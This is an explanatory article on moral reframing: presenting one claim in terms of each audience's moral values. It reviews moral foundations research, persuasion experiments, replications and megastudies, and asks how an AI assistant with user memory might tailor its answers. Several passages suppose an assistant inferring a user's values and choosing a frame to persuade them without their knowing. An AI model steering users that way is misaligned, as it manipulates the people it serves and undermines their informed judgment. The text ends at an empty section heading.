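# Moral reframing by AI assistants: presenting the same claim in terms of each user's values

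## What is moral reframing, and how could an AI assistant do it?

Moral reframing is a way of arguing for the same position in terms of moral values that the audience already holds, whether or not the speaker shares them. For example, a campaigner for same-sex marriage would usually talk about equal rights. *Moral reframing*, a review of the research by the social psychologists Feinberg and Willer (2019), suggests that the campaigner might instead talk to conservatives about the patriotism of gay Americans.

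Campaigners do this for a whole audience at once, in a speech or a leaflet. An AI assistant (a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) talks to each user separately, and many assistants now keep notes on a user between conversations. An assistant could therefore choose a moral frame for each user, meaning the moral words and reasons it uses to present a claim. It could do this for plain factual answers as well as for political arguments.

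### Where the idea comes from

Feinberg and Willer open their review with Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century advice to argue from the listener's own principles. The modern technique grew out of moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others have developed since 2004. The theory describes what people treat as a moral matter and leaves open whether they are right to do so.

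In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) contrasted moral foundations theory with an earlier tradition in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had studied how children come to understand justice, and Carol Gilligan had added care. Both took morality to be about protecting individuals. Haidt and Graham argued that most societies also treat loyalty to the group, respect for elders, and rules about food and sex as moral matters. They proposed five foundations, each a readiness to react emotionally to a certain kind of event. They compared the foundations to taste buds, which people everywhere share even though their cultures develop different cuisines. Cultures likewise build different virtues on the same foundations.

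| Foundation | Group | Origin proposed by Haidt and Graham | Item from their survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | individualizing | mothers' sensitivity to suffering in their young, later extended to others | "Whether or not someone was harmed" |
| Fairness | individualizing | cooperation between unrelated individuals | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" |
| Loyalty | binding | life in small kin groups, wary of outsiders | "Whether or not someone betrayed his or her group" |
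| Authority | binding | life in hierarchies, where leaders owe protection and followers owe respect | "Whether or not the people involved were of the same rank" |
| Purity | binding | disgust, which guards the body against disease and which many cultures extend to sin | "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" |

The group names come from later work. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) uses "individualizing" for care and fairness, which protect individuals, and "binding" for loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups and institutions together.

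The theory became famous for its account of American politics. Haidt and Graham asked 1,613 people how relevant fifteen such considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. People who placed themselves at the liberal end of the scale rated only care and fairness as highly relevant, while people at the conservative end rated all five foundations about equally. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported the same pattern with four methods, including counting words in sermons.

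Away from the extremes, liberals and conservatives differ less than is commonly thought. In the 2012 sample of 2,212 Americans, liberals rated the relevance of care at 4.00 on average and conservatives at 3.43, on a six-point scale. For purity, the averages were 2.33 and 3.02. Individual answers within each group typically varied by almost a full point around those averages, so the two groups overlap heavily. Conservatives rated care as more relevant than any of the binding foundations, although they scored highest on authority in the half of the questionnaire that asks for agreement with moral statements.

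Researchers have raised serious doubts about moral foundations theory. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that a five-foundation model fits people's questionnaire answers poorly. They got a good fit only after splitting the three binding foundations into five. They also cite evidence that the scores reflect people's politics rather than cause it. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, found that assumptions about who is vulnerable usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations do.

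Most of these criticisms need not undermine moral reframing. It requires that people differ in which moral reasons move them, and the five names are a useful way to sort those reasons even if they don't correspond to five mechanisms in the mind. The doubt about causes is a more serious problem. If loyalty scores result from party affiliation, a patriotic message may persuade a conservative because it sounds like it comes from a fellow conservative (a possibility Feinberg and Willer also raise), and the value itself may have little effect.

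In 2007, Haidt and Graham wondered whether liberal causes would win over moderates if advocates appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. Feinberg and Willer took up that question in 2013 with an environmental message that focused on filth and contamination, and in 2015 with arguments aimed at both liberals and conservatives. They reported that reframed arguments were often more persuasive.

Feinberg and Willer define moral reframing more narrowly than the start of this section does, applying it only to positions that the person would not normally support. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, likewise restrict it to issues that the audience opposes on ideological grounds, and note that it may require a speaker to embrace values he or she does not hold. An assistant will often be answering somebody who has no position, so the broader definition is more useful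 here. Willer, talking to Krebs in *How Can I Convince You?*, described the values as ones "you assume that they may have", and that assumption will be important later.

### One fact in five wordings

Take a fact that people ask assistants about. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes figures for how well the measles vaccine protects. In CDC's *Measles Vaccination* the figure is 97% for two doses and 93% for one. CDC's *Questions About Measles* puts it in everyday terms: about 3 in 100 people who have had both doses will still get measles if they meet the virus. The page for clinicians, CDC's *Measles Vaccine Recommendations*, attaches a range of 67% to 100% to the two-dose figure, which the pages for the public leave out. A plain answer might run:

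> Two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective at preventing measles. About 3 in 100 people who have had both doses will still get measles if they are exposed to the virus.

For a user who puts care first, an assistant could write:

> Measles gives a child a high fever and a miserable rash, and it can lead to serious complications. Two doses of the vaccine are about 97% effective at protecting a child from measles. About 3 in 100 people who have had both doses will still get measles if exposed to the virus, but their illness tends to be milder.

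For a user who cares most about loyalty:

> Good neighbors look out for each other. Some people in your community are too young or have immune systems too weak for the measles vaccine, so they depend on everyone else to get vaccinated. Two doses are about 97% effective at preventing measles. About 3 in 100 people who have had both doses will still get measles if exposed, but they are less likely to pass it on.

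For a user who respects authority:

> Doctors and the CDC, the nation's public health agency, recommend two doses of measles vaccine for every child, one at 12 to 15 months and one at four to six years, before school starts. Keeping to that schedule is part of a parent's duty. Two doses are about 97% effective at preventing measles. About 3 in 100 people who have had both will still get it if they are exposed to the virus.

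And for a user who thinks in terms of purity:

> Measles is a disgusting disease, and a child's body should stay clean of it. Two doses of the vaccine are about 97% effective at keeping it out. About 3 in 100 people who have had both doses will still get measles if exposed to the virus.

That last example is modeled on a real message. Winters, Christie and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes*, showed parents in Argentina a UNICEF post about keeping children free from "disgusting diseases like polio and measles". The team took its wording from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists virtue words and violation words for each foundation. For purity, the virtue words include "pure" and "pristine", and the violation words include "disgusting" and "disease". Winters and colleagues warn that such language could stigmatize people who have had measles.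 Valuing purity can also make some parents wary of the vaccine, because they worry that the ingredients are impure or prefer what they regard as natural immunity.

All five answers include the 97% and the 3 in 100, but they open with different reasons and use different supporting facts. Only the care version mentions the milder illness, only the loyalty version mentions the reduced spread, and only the authority version mentions the schedule. A moral frame can therefore change which facts an answer includes as well as its wording, which raises the separate question of whether answers like these still make the same claim.

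Even a plain answer, or a generic message written for everybody, can have a moral frame that nobody chose with a particular reader in mind. According to *COVID-19 Vaccine Framing and Acceptance Among Adults Who Are Vaccine Hesitant*, vaccination messages frequently rely on institutional authority, so an assistant that adds "according to the CDC" has already moved slightly towards the authority version. In *Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy*, Heine and Wolters (2021) measured how strongly each moral foundation figured in the Dutch government's ordinary vaccination brochures from 2011 to 2019.

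### From a user's values to an answer

To turn the plain answer into one of the others, an assistant needs some idea of what the user values. Many assistants have a settings field for standing instructions, where a user could write that they judge most things by who gets hurt. People also mention their values in conversation, and an assistant with memory can use those remarks later. It might save the note "family comes first for this user" while helping to plan a reunion in March, then read it again in October when the user asks about measles.

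Failing that, the assistant can infer the user's values from what they say. Repeatedly describing things as cruel suggests different values from repeatedly describing them as a betrayal. Weaker cues include a mention of church or military service, or a passing complaint about a politician. An assistant may use cues like these to guess the user's group ("probably conservative") and then guess their values from the group ("so loyalty, authority and purity"), and either guess can be wrong.

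A person's measured values are the ones they have stated, in a questionnaire or in conversation, while their presumed values are the ones somebody attributes to them because of a label. Inferring values from a label is less reliable than it feels. In their study of moral stereotypes, Graham and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaire as a "typical conservative" would. The average answer for the relevance of care was 2.46, about a point below the 3.43 that actual conservatives gave for themselves. Participants correctly judged the direction of the political differences but exaggerated their size, for their own side as well as the other. A language model learns about conservatives largely from what people write about them, so it could well pick up the same exaggeration.

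The assistant then chooses a frame. Feinberg and Willer point out that moral foundations are broad, so a message can appeal to the right one and still fail to persuade. Fairness can mean equality or reward in proportion to effort, and liberals respond more to equality. Zakharin and Bates similarly found that loyalty to clan and loyalty to country behave as separate factors. The measles answer above is about neighbors, but a version for a patriot might mention that the United States eliminated measles in 2000 and ask the reader to help keep it that way. The claim also has to suit the frame, because a message that doesn't link the two convincingly will probably fail.

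Researchers had automated the choosing and writing of moral frames before ChatGPT came out. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes a topic, a stance and a set of moral foundations. It searches an index of 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic, and a classifier labels each sentence with the foundations it appeals to. The system discards any sentence that appeals to no foundation or to one outside the set. From the rest, it keeps claims and evidence that match the stance, groups them by theme and joins them into paragraphs. On globalization, it produced an argument about weakened nation-states and lost traditions when given the binding foundations, and one about gender inequality and harm to indigenous people when given the individualizing foundations.

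The labelling was the weakest step. On a test set of 220 arguments, the classifier averaged 0.40 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the automatic labels in the training data, and only 44 were accepted by both. It is often debatable which moral foundation a sentence appeals to, even when people do the labelling.

A present-day language model can reframe a claim without any of that machinery. A single instruction to explain something to a person who values loyalty is enough. A model with a saved note about the user might shift its frame without being told to, though whether assistants do this in practice is an empirical question. People seldom think of reframing. In Feinberg and Willer's 2015 work, fewer than 10% of participants wrote a reframed argument when asked to persuade the other side, even with a cash prize on offer.

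### Explaining, persuading and ghostwriting

Suppose a parent asks how well the measles vaccine works, and the assistant frames its answer in terms of loyalty. The assistant is explaining a fact that its own user asked about, and it uses the frame to connect that fact with something the parent cares about.

Now suppose the parent has said that they will not vaccinate, and the assistant chooses the loyalty version because it is the most likely to change their mind. The assistant may be following instructions from its developer or the company that deployed it, or it may have learned the habit in training. The text could be word for word what the first parent received, so it is hard to tell persuasion from explanation by reading the answer alone.

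A parent who is already convinced might also ask for help with a letter to a sister who is not. The parent then decides what to argue and to whom, can see which values the letter appeals to, and signs it. Most research on moral reframing likewise involves an advocate addressing an audience. Willer told Krebs that an advocate can use the technique for sincere coalition-building or as a "deeply cynical" tool of manipulation. Which of these the letter becomes is largely up to the parent. From here on, the subject is the assistant explaining something to its own user or trying to persuade them, when the user may not know that anyone chose a frame.

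## Do arguments recast in an audience's moral terms persuade more?

In most experiments on moral reframing, researchers write two or more short messages in favor of one position, randomly assign each participant to read one, and ask how strongly the participant supports the position. If conservatives who read a loyalty message support it more than conservatives who read a fairness message, the researchers attribute the difference to the moral frame.

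Most early experiments found that arguments were more persuasive when recast in the audience's moral terms. Larger experiments have since tended to find smaller effects, and several teams have found none. There is also some evidence that a moral message works about as well on people it wasn't written for, which would weaken the case for giving each user a different one.

### The founding experiments

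For their 2013 paper, Feinberg and Willer examined newspaper opinion pieces and video advertisements and found that moral arguments for protecting the environment were mostly about care. They then wrote a message about purity, which described pollution as disgusting. Conservatives who read it supported environmental legislation more than conservatives who read a care message or a control text. They also believed more strongly in global warming than those who read the care message, according to Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism*.

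*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) reported six more studies. In two of them, participants wrote the arguments themselves. Fewer than one in ten reframed their arguments, and most relied on their own side's values. Of 93 liberals trying to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, 74% appealed to care or fairness, and a third directly contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Of 84 conservatives trying to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, 70% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity.

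People find it easier to recognize a reframed argument than to write one. When Feinberg and Willer showed new participants a pair of arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side. Some of them still said they would not use it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla offered 249 liberals a choice of two environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the reframed one because they expected it to work. Those who rejected it mostly wanted to stay true to their own values.

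The remaining four studies from 2015 tested whether reframed arguments work. Participants read an article of roughly 250 to 350 words, then answered questions on a five-point scale.

| Position | Participants | Articles compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 258 | purity; fairness | Conservatives supported Obamacare by 0.38 points more after the purity article |
| High military spending | 306 | fairness; loyalty and authority | Liberals were 0.52 points more supportive after the fairness article |
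| Same-sex marriage | 261 | loyalty; fairness; the history of skiing | Conservatives were 0.58 points more supportive after the loyalty article than after the fairness one, and 0.52 more than after the skiing one |
| English as official language | 278 | fairness; the history of neckties | Liberals were 0.42 points more supportive after the fairness article |

The choice of article mostly made little difference to people who already leaned towards the position. Conservatives who read about fairness were no more opposed to same-sex marriage than those who read about skiing, so annoyance at the fairness article does not seem to explain why the loyalty article did better.

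The "conservatives" in these results are not very conservative. As is common, Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for a person one standard deviation to the right of their average participant, but their participants leaned liberal. In the health care study, that person would score about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The results are therefore better evidence about people just right of center than about committed opponents.

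Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, used the technique to attack candidates in the 2016 presidential election. About ten weeks before the vote, they showed 397 Americans a message against Donald Trump. The loyalty version was about his alleged draft dodging during the Vietnam War, and the fairness version was about his alleged discrimination against Muslims. Conservatives who read the fairness version rated their likelihood of voting for him at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 56 among those who read the loyalty version.

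A parallel study of 392 people used messages against Hillary Clinton. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for her at 63 after reading that she had taken millions of dollars from Wall Street banks, and at 76 after reading that she had failed American soldiers in Benghazi. But they were equally willing to accept her as president after either message, and the tests of whether the messages affected liberals and conservatives differently were inconclusive.

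Neither study had a control group that read no attack, so it is unclear whether the matched message lowered support or the mismatched one raised it. The two messages also made different accusations, so conservatives may have thought worse of Trump for dodging the draft, regardless of the moral language used.

Moral reframing can also help a candidate. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer in which candidates with progressive policies used the language of the binding foundations and gained support among conservatives without losing any among liberals. Such a candidate can give the same speech to everyone instead of tailoring it to each audience.

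### Why a matched message might persuade

Feinberg and Willer think a matched message works by making the position seem to fit the reader's values. Their fairness article on the military argued that military service can help disadvantaged people escape poverty and reach equal standing. Liberals who read it agreed more with statements such as "The military is an institution that helps reduce inequality in the United States", and this increased agreement statistically accounted for their greater support for military spending. Readers also found the article original, but its originality did not further explain their support after the researchers controlled for the increased agreement.

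This is close to ordinary persuasion by argument, because the readers had accepted a claim about what the military does, and that claim could be true or false.

In the marriage study, Feinberg and Willer asked readers directly how far the article's message resonated with their values. Conservatives scored the loyalty article higher than the fairness article, and the scores again accounted for the difference in support. In the English-language study, participants filled in the moral foundations questionnaire before reading anything. The fairness article persuaded those who put fairness well above the other foundations and had no detectable effect on those who did not.

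This evidence has a gap because Feinberg and Willer could randomly assign which article people read, but not whether they felt it fitted their values. A reader persuaded for another reason, such as the message seeming to come from their own side, might also say that it resonated. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites earlier research supporting both this explanation and the one based on values. Which is correct matters for an AI assistant because, unlike a conservative environmentalist who talks to other conservatives about loyalty, it would only sound like a member of the group.

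### Conservatives also respond to care and fairness

The original idea was that liberals respond to individualizing arguments (care and fairness) and conservatives to binding ones (loyalty, authority and purity). But the finding that conservatives rate all five foundations about equally suggests that a good argument about care or fairness should persuade them too.

In an experiment on this point, Jansson and Strimling predicted that individualizing arguments would move everybody and that binding arguments would move only conservatives. In 2018 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to rate their agreement with nine positions on a scale from -100 to 100. Some positions were traditionally liberal, such as universal healthcare and same-sex marriage, and others were traditionally conservative, such as banning pornography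 and protecting the military budget.

A week later the participants rated the same positions again. A third of them, roughly, did so without reading anything. The others first read a short argument for each position, either individualizing every time or binding every time. After attention checks, 375 people remained. Their agreement changed as follows, averaged over the nine positions:

| | No argument | Individualizing arguments | Binding arguments |
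|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | -3.3 | +5.6 | -5.5 |
| Conservatives | -3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

The right kind of argument raised agreement by about five points. Agreement fell slightly among people who read no argument, so the gain over that group was eight or nine points, or about 4% of the length of the scale. Binding arguments worked no better than no argument for liberals, while the two kinds of argument worked about equally well for conservatives.

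Jansson and Strimling also gave participants the moral foundations questionnaire at the end. People with higher binding scores shifted their views more in response to binding arguments, and people with higher individualizing scores shifted more in response to individualizing ones. Once the analysis included these scores, political ideology no longer predicted how much people shifted. This supports the idea that the effect depends on people's values, although the study does not establish whether those values shape their politics or the reverse.

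Each figure in the table is based on only about 50 people. Three of the nine positions didn't follow the predicted pattern, though results for single positions were too noisy to mean much. The individualizing and binding arguments also gave different reasons for each position, so Jansson and Strimling did not test the same argument in two sets of moral terms.

Even so, the result weakens the case for tailoring. The best single message for all 375 people would have been about care and fairness, and a separate version for the conservatives would have gained nothing.

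This result seems to contradict the 2015 study of same-sex marriage, in which a fairness argument had no effect on conservatives. The effect of such arguments may depend on the issue. Americans had been hearing about equal rights for same-sex couples for years, and the conservatives open to that argument may already have accepted it. Jansson and Strimling averaged over nine issues, including several on which conservatives had no ideological reason to resist.

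In the 2023 candidate study, binding language won over conservatives without losing support among liberals, which points to a different generic message. Jansson and Strimling suggest that such language also makes a candidate seem less of an outsider to conservatives. That would help a politician more than it would help an argument with no speaker.

### Failed replications

Kim and colleagues ran one of the most useful tests for thinking about AI assistants, because they compared moral messages with a plain version. In February 2021 they told 705 American adults that it was important to protect the natural environment, and that recycling, using less and driving less could make a big difference. One group read only this message, while three others read it with an added appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. In a pilot study, most people could tell which moral foundation each message appealed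 to.

The team had preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They expected the moral messages to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. None of the three messages did, either in people's intentions to do things like composting or in their willingness to receive more information about protecting the environment.

Kim and colleagues departed from Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment by writing new messages and by measuring intentions instead of attitudes and support for legislation. Only 30% of their participants were conservative. They also acknowledge that the plain message, which mentioned "the places we live in", may have appealed slightly to loyalty.

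Another well-known result has held up less well in replications. In 2016, Wolsko and colleagues reported that an environmental appeal to patriotism and civic duty narrowed the political gap in climate attitudes, conservation intentions and donations. Kim and colleagues mention an unpublished 2018 study in which Crawford failed to reproduce the main findings. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) later made a preregistered attempt to replicate the result in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not close the political divide in attitudes or intentions. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*.

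*Green and Good* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, suggests one way to reconcile these failures with the earlier successes. Messages about climate change that matched a person's moral foundations did not increase support for policy or seem more effective to the reader, but messages that clashed with them seemed less effective. If that is right, matched messages may have done better in earlier experiments partly because the mismatch weakened the messages they were compared with.

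### Two climate megastudies

A megastudy tests many messages in one large experiment, with the same control group and questions for all of them. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. A journal accepted their plan before they ran the study. The team included Feinberg and let the inventors of each strategy revise their messages before the test.

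Six of the ten messages improved several of the attitudes that the team measured, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. A summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website breaks the results down by message. At least two of the messages appealed to values in the binding group, and both did well:

- **Purity.** This message produced the largest rise in concern about climate change, at 2.47 points.
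- **System preservation.** This strategy presents protecting the environment as patriotic, a way to preserve the American way of life. It produced the largest rise in people's intentions to take political action, at 3.67 points.

So moral messages can shift attitudes, at least slightly. But if these messages worked because they matched conservative values, they should have moved Republicans much more than Democrats, and Voelkel and colleagues found little difference by party for the ten messages overall. Of 90 tests for such a difference, 12 were statistically significant, compared with the four or five expected by chance. People who were already concerned about climate change tended to move more than people who were not.

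None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes, and one about the scientific consensus reduced them by nearly 4 points. Changes in participants' donations did not match changes in their stated attitudes.

A second megastudy had more favorable results. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging Americans to speak up, take political action or give money for the climate, with an even larger sample of 31,324 people. Feinberg, Fuller and Willer contributed a message about protecting America's natural wonders from pollution, which was among the most effective. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), it was one of two messages that got Republicans to take financial action, such as donating or committing to divest from fossil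 fuels.

The other message that moved Republicans was that collective action had worked before and that taking part feels good. It was also the most consistently effective of the 17 messages, raising some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 points, and it worked best for Democrats. Using it doesn't require guessing anyone's moral foundations. The two megastudies had conflicting results on whether a purity message can increase donations, possibly in part because they used different messages and asked for money in different ways.

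### Masks, refugees and other kinds of matching

Much of this research is about the environment. One of the better results for moral reframing on other topics comes from *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023). Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues first surveyed 533 Americans about their values and their views on masks. People who cared more about loyalty, and who identified more strongly with America, held stronger beliefs against masks. Conservatives also often said that wearing one was their own choice. The researchers therefore made one video about protecting community and country, and another about liberty, which argued that masks would help people avoid lockdowns.

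In a preregistered experiment, 597 conservatives watched the loyalty video, the liberty video, a purely scientific video, a combination of all three, or an unrelated video. Those who saw the loyalty video had weaker anti-mask beliefs than those who saw the unrelated one, and the difference remained a week later. The liberty and science videos had no clear effect. The combined video had an effect that day, but the effect had faded a week later.

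The liberty video failed even though it appealed to something conservatives had mentioned themselves. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that people who already doubted masks did not believe masks would keep them free. A message can therefore match the reader's values and still fail if the link between the value and the claim is hard to accept.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the loyalty video worked better than the science video, but their main tests compare each with the unrelated video, and they report no direct test of one against the other. The effect on behavior is also doubtful. The planned analysis found no increase in mask-wearing, and an increase around friends and family appeared only in a later analysis that adjusted for how much people had liked the video.

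*Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* also found an effect on attitudes but not on behavior. Care and fairness messages made people more willing to vote for a pro-refugee candidate, though they had no effect on two other measures of attitudes or on what people did to help refugees. However, Feinberg and Willer cite a 2013 study by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty in which a message based on all three binding foundations made conservatives more likely to recycle, with effects that lasted 14 weeks.

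Moral reframing is a form of what psychologists call message matching. In 2022, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives. According to Jansson and Strimling's summary of it, matching can change attitudes, intentions and behavior, especially when the message fits a person's goals, beliefs or values.

That makes moral reframing more plausible but cannot settle whether it works. The 702 tests cover many kinds of motive, such as whether people respond more to possible gains or to possible losses. Success in matching messages to that difference tells us little about whether an appeal to loyalty will persuade a conservative. Pooling the tests also carries over any bias in the original studies, including a tendency to publish successful ones.

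### Why the results differ

What a gain from a matched message means depends on what researchers compared it with. In the health care and candidate studies, they compared it with a mismatched message, so a gain might only reflect how weak that message was. In the English-language and mask studies, they compared it with a text or video on an unrelated subject. A gain there shows that the message as a whole persuaded people, but its facts and reasons could have contributed as well as its moral frame. Neither comparison shows what an assistant would gain by adding a moral frame to a plain answer. Testing that requires a comparison with a generic message that has the same content. Kim and colleagues used roughly this comparison and found no gain.

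Sample size probably explains much of the rest. The 19-point difference in support for Trump comes from a sample of 85 conservatives. With so few people, only a large difference is statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Feinberg and Willer's differences of 0.38 to 0.58 on a five-point scale are roughly 10 to 15% of the scale's length. Jansson and Strimling's are 4 or 5%, and those in the megastudy of the most-cited climate messages are between 1 and 4%. The comparisons behind these numbers differ, but the larger studies clearly found smaller effects.

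Kim and colleagues planned their study around effects as large as those in earlier papers, so they could easily have missed a gain of 2 percentage points. Their result is evidence against a large effect, but a small one is still possible.

The issue and the date may also matter. By 2021, most Americans had been hearing about the environment for decades, so a few sentences were unlikely to change their plans. Masks were a new subject in 2020, and people may have been more open to a new reason to wear one. Messages can also go out of date. In the megastudy of the most-cited messages, strategies did better after their inventors revised them than in the pilot studies. The summary on Giglietto's website reports a weak correlation between the amount of revision and the size of the effect.

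Message length is a less convincing explanation. Feinberg and Willer blamed the mixed results of a 2014 study by Day and colleagues on its single-sentence messages, and the articles they showed their own participants were much longer. But Jansson and Strimling used only a few sentences per argument and still changed people's minds.

Finally, most of these researchers used a person's politics as a stand-in for their values. If many conservatives care more about fairness than purity, a purity message won't appeal to what they care about most. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) therefore tested messages matched to each participant's own top values.

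Moral arguments can probably shift opinion by a few percentage points. It is much less certain whether choosing a different moral argument for each political side helps. The best evidence that it does comes from small studies, and the megastudy of the most-cited climate messages found little difference between the parties.

### Supporting a policy and believing a fact

Almost all of these experiments measure whether people support a policy or a candidate, or intend to do something. When an assistant explains how well the measles vaccine works, the important outcome is whether the user ends up with an accurate idea of its effectiveness, and none of these studies measured anything like that.

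Moral frames may persuade people less about facts than about what to support or do. Fairness can be a reason to want universal health care, and loyalty to one's neighbors can be a reason to get vaccinated, but loyalty is not evidence that two doses are 97% effective. At most, the moral frame might make a suspicious reader more willing to consider the evidence.

A few of the studies come closer to measuring factual belief. In 2013, Feinberg and Willer asked about global warming. Kaplan and colleagues asked how well masks protect the wearer and other people, but they combined those two questions with 14 others into a single score. Their results therefore can't show whether the loyalty video changed people's factual beliefs or mainly their attitudes.

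The most informative figures come from Voelkel and colleagues, who measured belief in climate change separately from concern and political intentions. A message about the scientific consensus raised belief the most, by about 3.1 percentage points, or around 14% of the gap between the parties, according to the summary on Giglietto's website. The purity message did best on concern, and the system preservation message did best on political intentions. The differences between the leading messages may be small, but the pattern is consistent with evidence being better at changing what people believe and moral frames being better at changing how much they care.

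### A side effect on compromise

Moral language may also change how people hold an opinion. In three experiments, reported in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022), American adults read moral or nonmoral arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but those who read the moral ones came to see the issue as more of a moral matter and became less willing to compromise on it. The nonmoral arguments made people see it as less of a moral matter.

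Feinberg and Willer cite a similar, earlier finding by Marietta that people reasoned about a political issue in absolutes and took more extreme positions when he described it in sacred terms. These effects come from moral language in general, so a message matched to its audience's values would not necessarily avoid them.

For a campaigner, winning support may justify making the audience somewhat less flexible. This is harder to justify when a user has only asked for information. A parent who asks how well a vaccine works may regard it as a practical question. An answer that presents vaccination as a parent's duty may make them surer about vaccinating their own child, but also less patient with a sister who wants to wait a few months.

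## What happens when the guess about a person's values is right or wrong?

When an assistant guesses a user's values, it often has even weaker evidence than the person's politics. Suppose a mother once mentioned her church while planning a bake sale, and now asks how well the measles vaccine works. The assistant might assume that she values purity most and tell her that a child's body should stay clean of a disgusting disease. A questionnaire might have shown that she cares most about whether children suffer.

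The assistant would then presume that she values purity, when her measured value is care. She would get a mismatched message, and the assistant would have no sign that it had guessed wrong unless she objected.

### Most people put care first

Reinero and colleagues tested whether measuring a person's top moral value is better than assuming it, in three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. Two were preregistered and used census-matched samples balanced between liberals and conservatives.

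Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. But messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

A message about care matched the values of most participants, so sending one to everyone would have produced mostly correct matches without measuring anyone's values.

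Participants in *Green and Good* also scored higher on average for fairness (4.97 on a six-point scale) and care (4.90) than for the three binding foundations (3.34 to 3.59). The sample was 63% liberal, which probably widened the gap.

A care message can also fail to match a person's values. In the same experiment, the care and loyalty messages both seemed less effective than a plain statement about climate change to people who did not strongly endorse the value the message appealed to. But because average care scores were so high, a care message should put off fewer people than a loyalty message.

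A Norwegian experiment with 3,868 people, *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?*, suggests that a wrong guess matters more with some people than with others. Participants who valued care and equality tended to agree with every appeal for climate action, whatever its moral frame. Those who valued loyalty, authority and purity tended to disagree with every appeal except the one about national interests and respect for local communities. That appeal narrowed the political gap in agreement but did not change people's broader attitudes to climate change.

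A tailored frame may be most useful for people who aren't persuaded by the usual arguments, but most frames fail with these same people. Frames can also fail with liberals, who rated the loyalty message in *Green and Good* as less effective than the plain statement.

### Listening before tailoring

One way to avoid guessing is to let people talk first. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022), in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment on abortion with 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters. The canvassers worked for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which campaigns for abortion rights. They listened for the moral values each voter expressed, then tailored their appeals to them.

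People often tell canvassers what they value without being asked. In a conversation reported by KFF Health News, a voter explained her view of abortion by saying "There should be no judgment." Her explanation is a better guide to how to talk to her than her party registration.

The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action. The evidence that they changed attitudes to abortion policy was weaker, but an earlier study of long canvassing conversations had found no effect on those attitudes. Listening for values may explain the improvement.

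It is hard to be sure, because the two studies may have differed in other ways. The experiment compared a control group with voters who had the conversation, so some voters may have responded to being heard rather than to the tailored appeal. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the experiment would also have needed a group of voters whose canvassers listened just as carefully but gave everyone the same appeal.

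If tailoring does help, the speaker may not need to resemble the listener. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) pooled this experiment with five others on canvassing. The conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. The estimated effect was only 0.007 larger when canvasser and voter were of the same race, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The team surveyed campaigners and academics, 80% of whom had expected shared race to help.

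This is mildly encouraging for an AI assistant, which has no race or age to match a user's. But the canvassers were all human, and the analysis did not cover whether they seemed to be on the voter's political side.

### Shared values in online arguments

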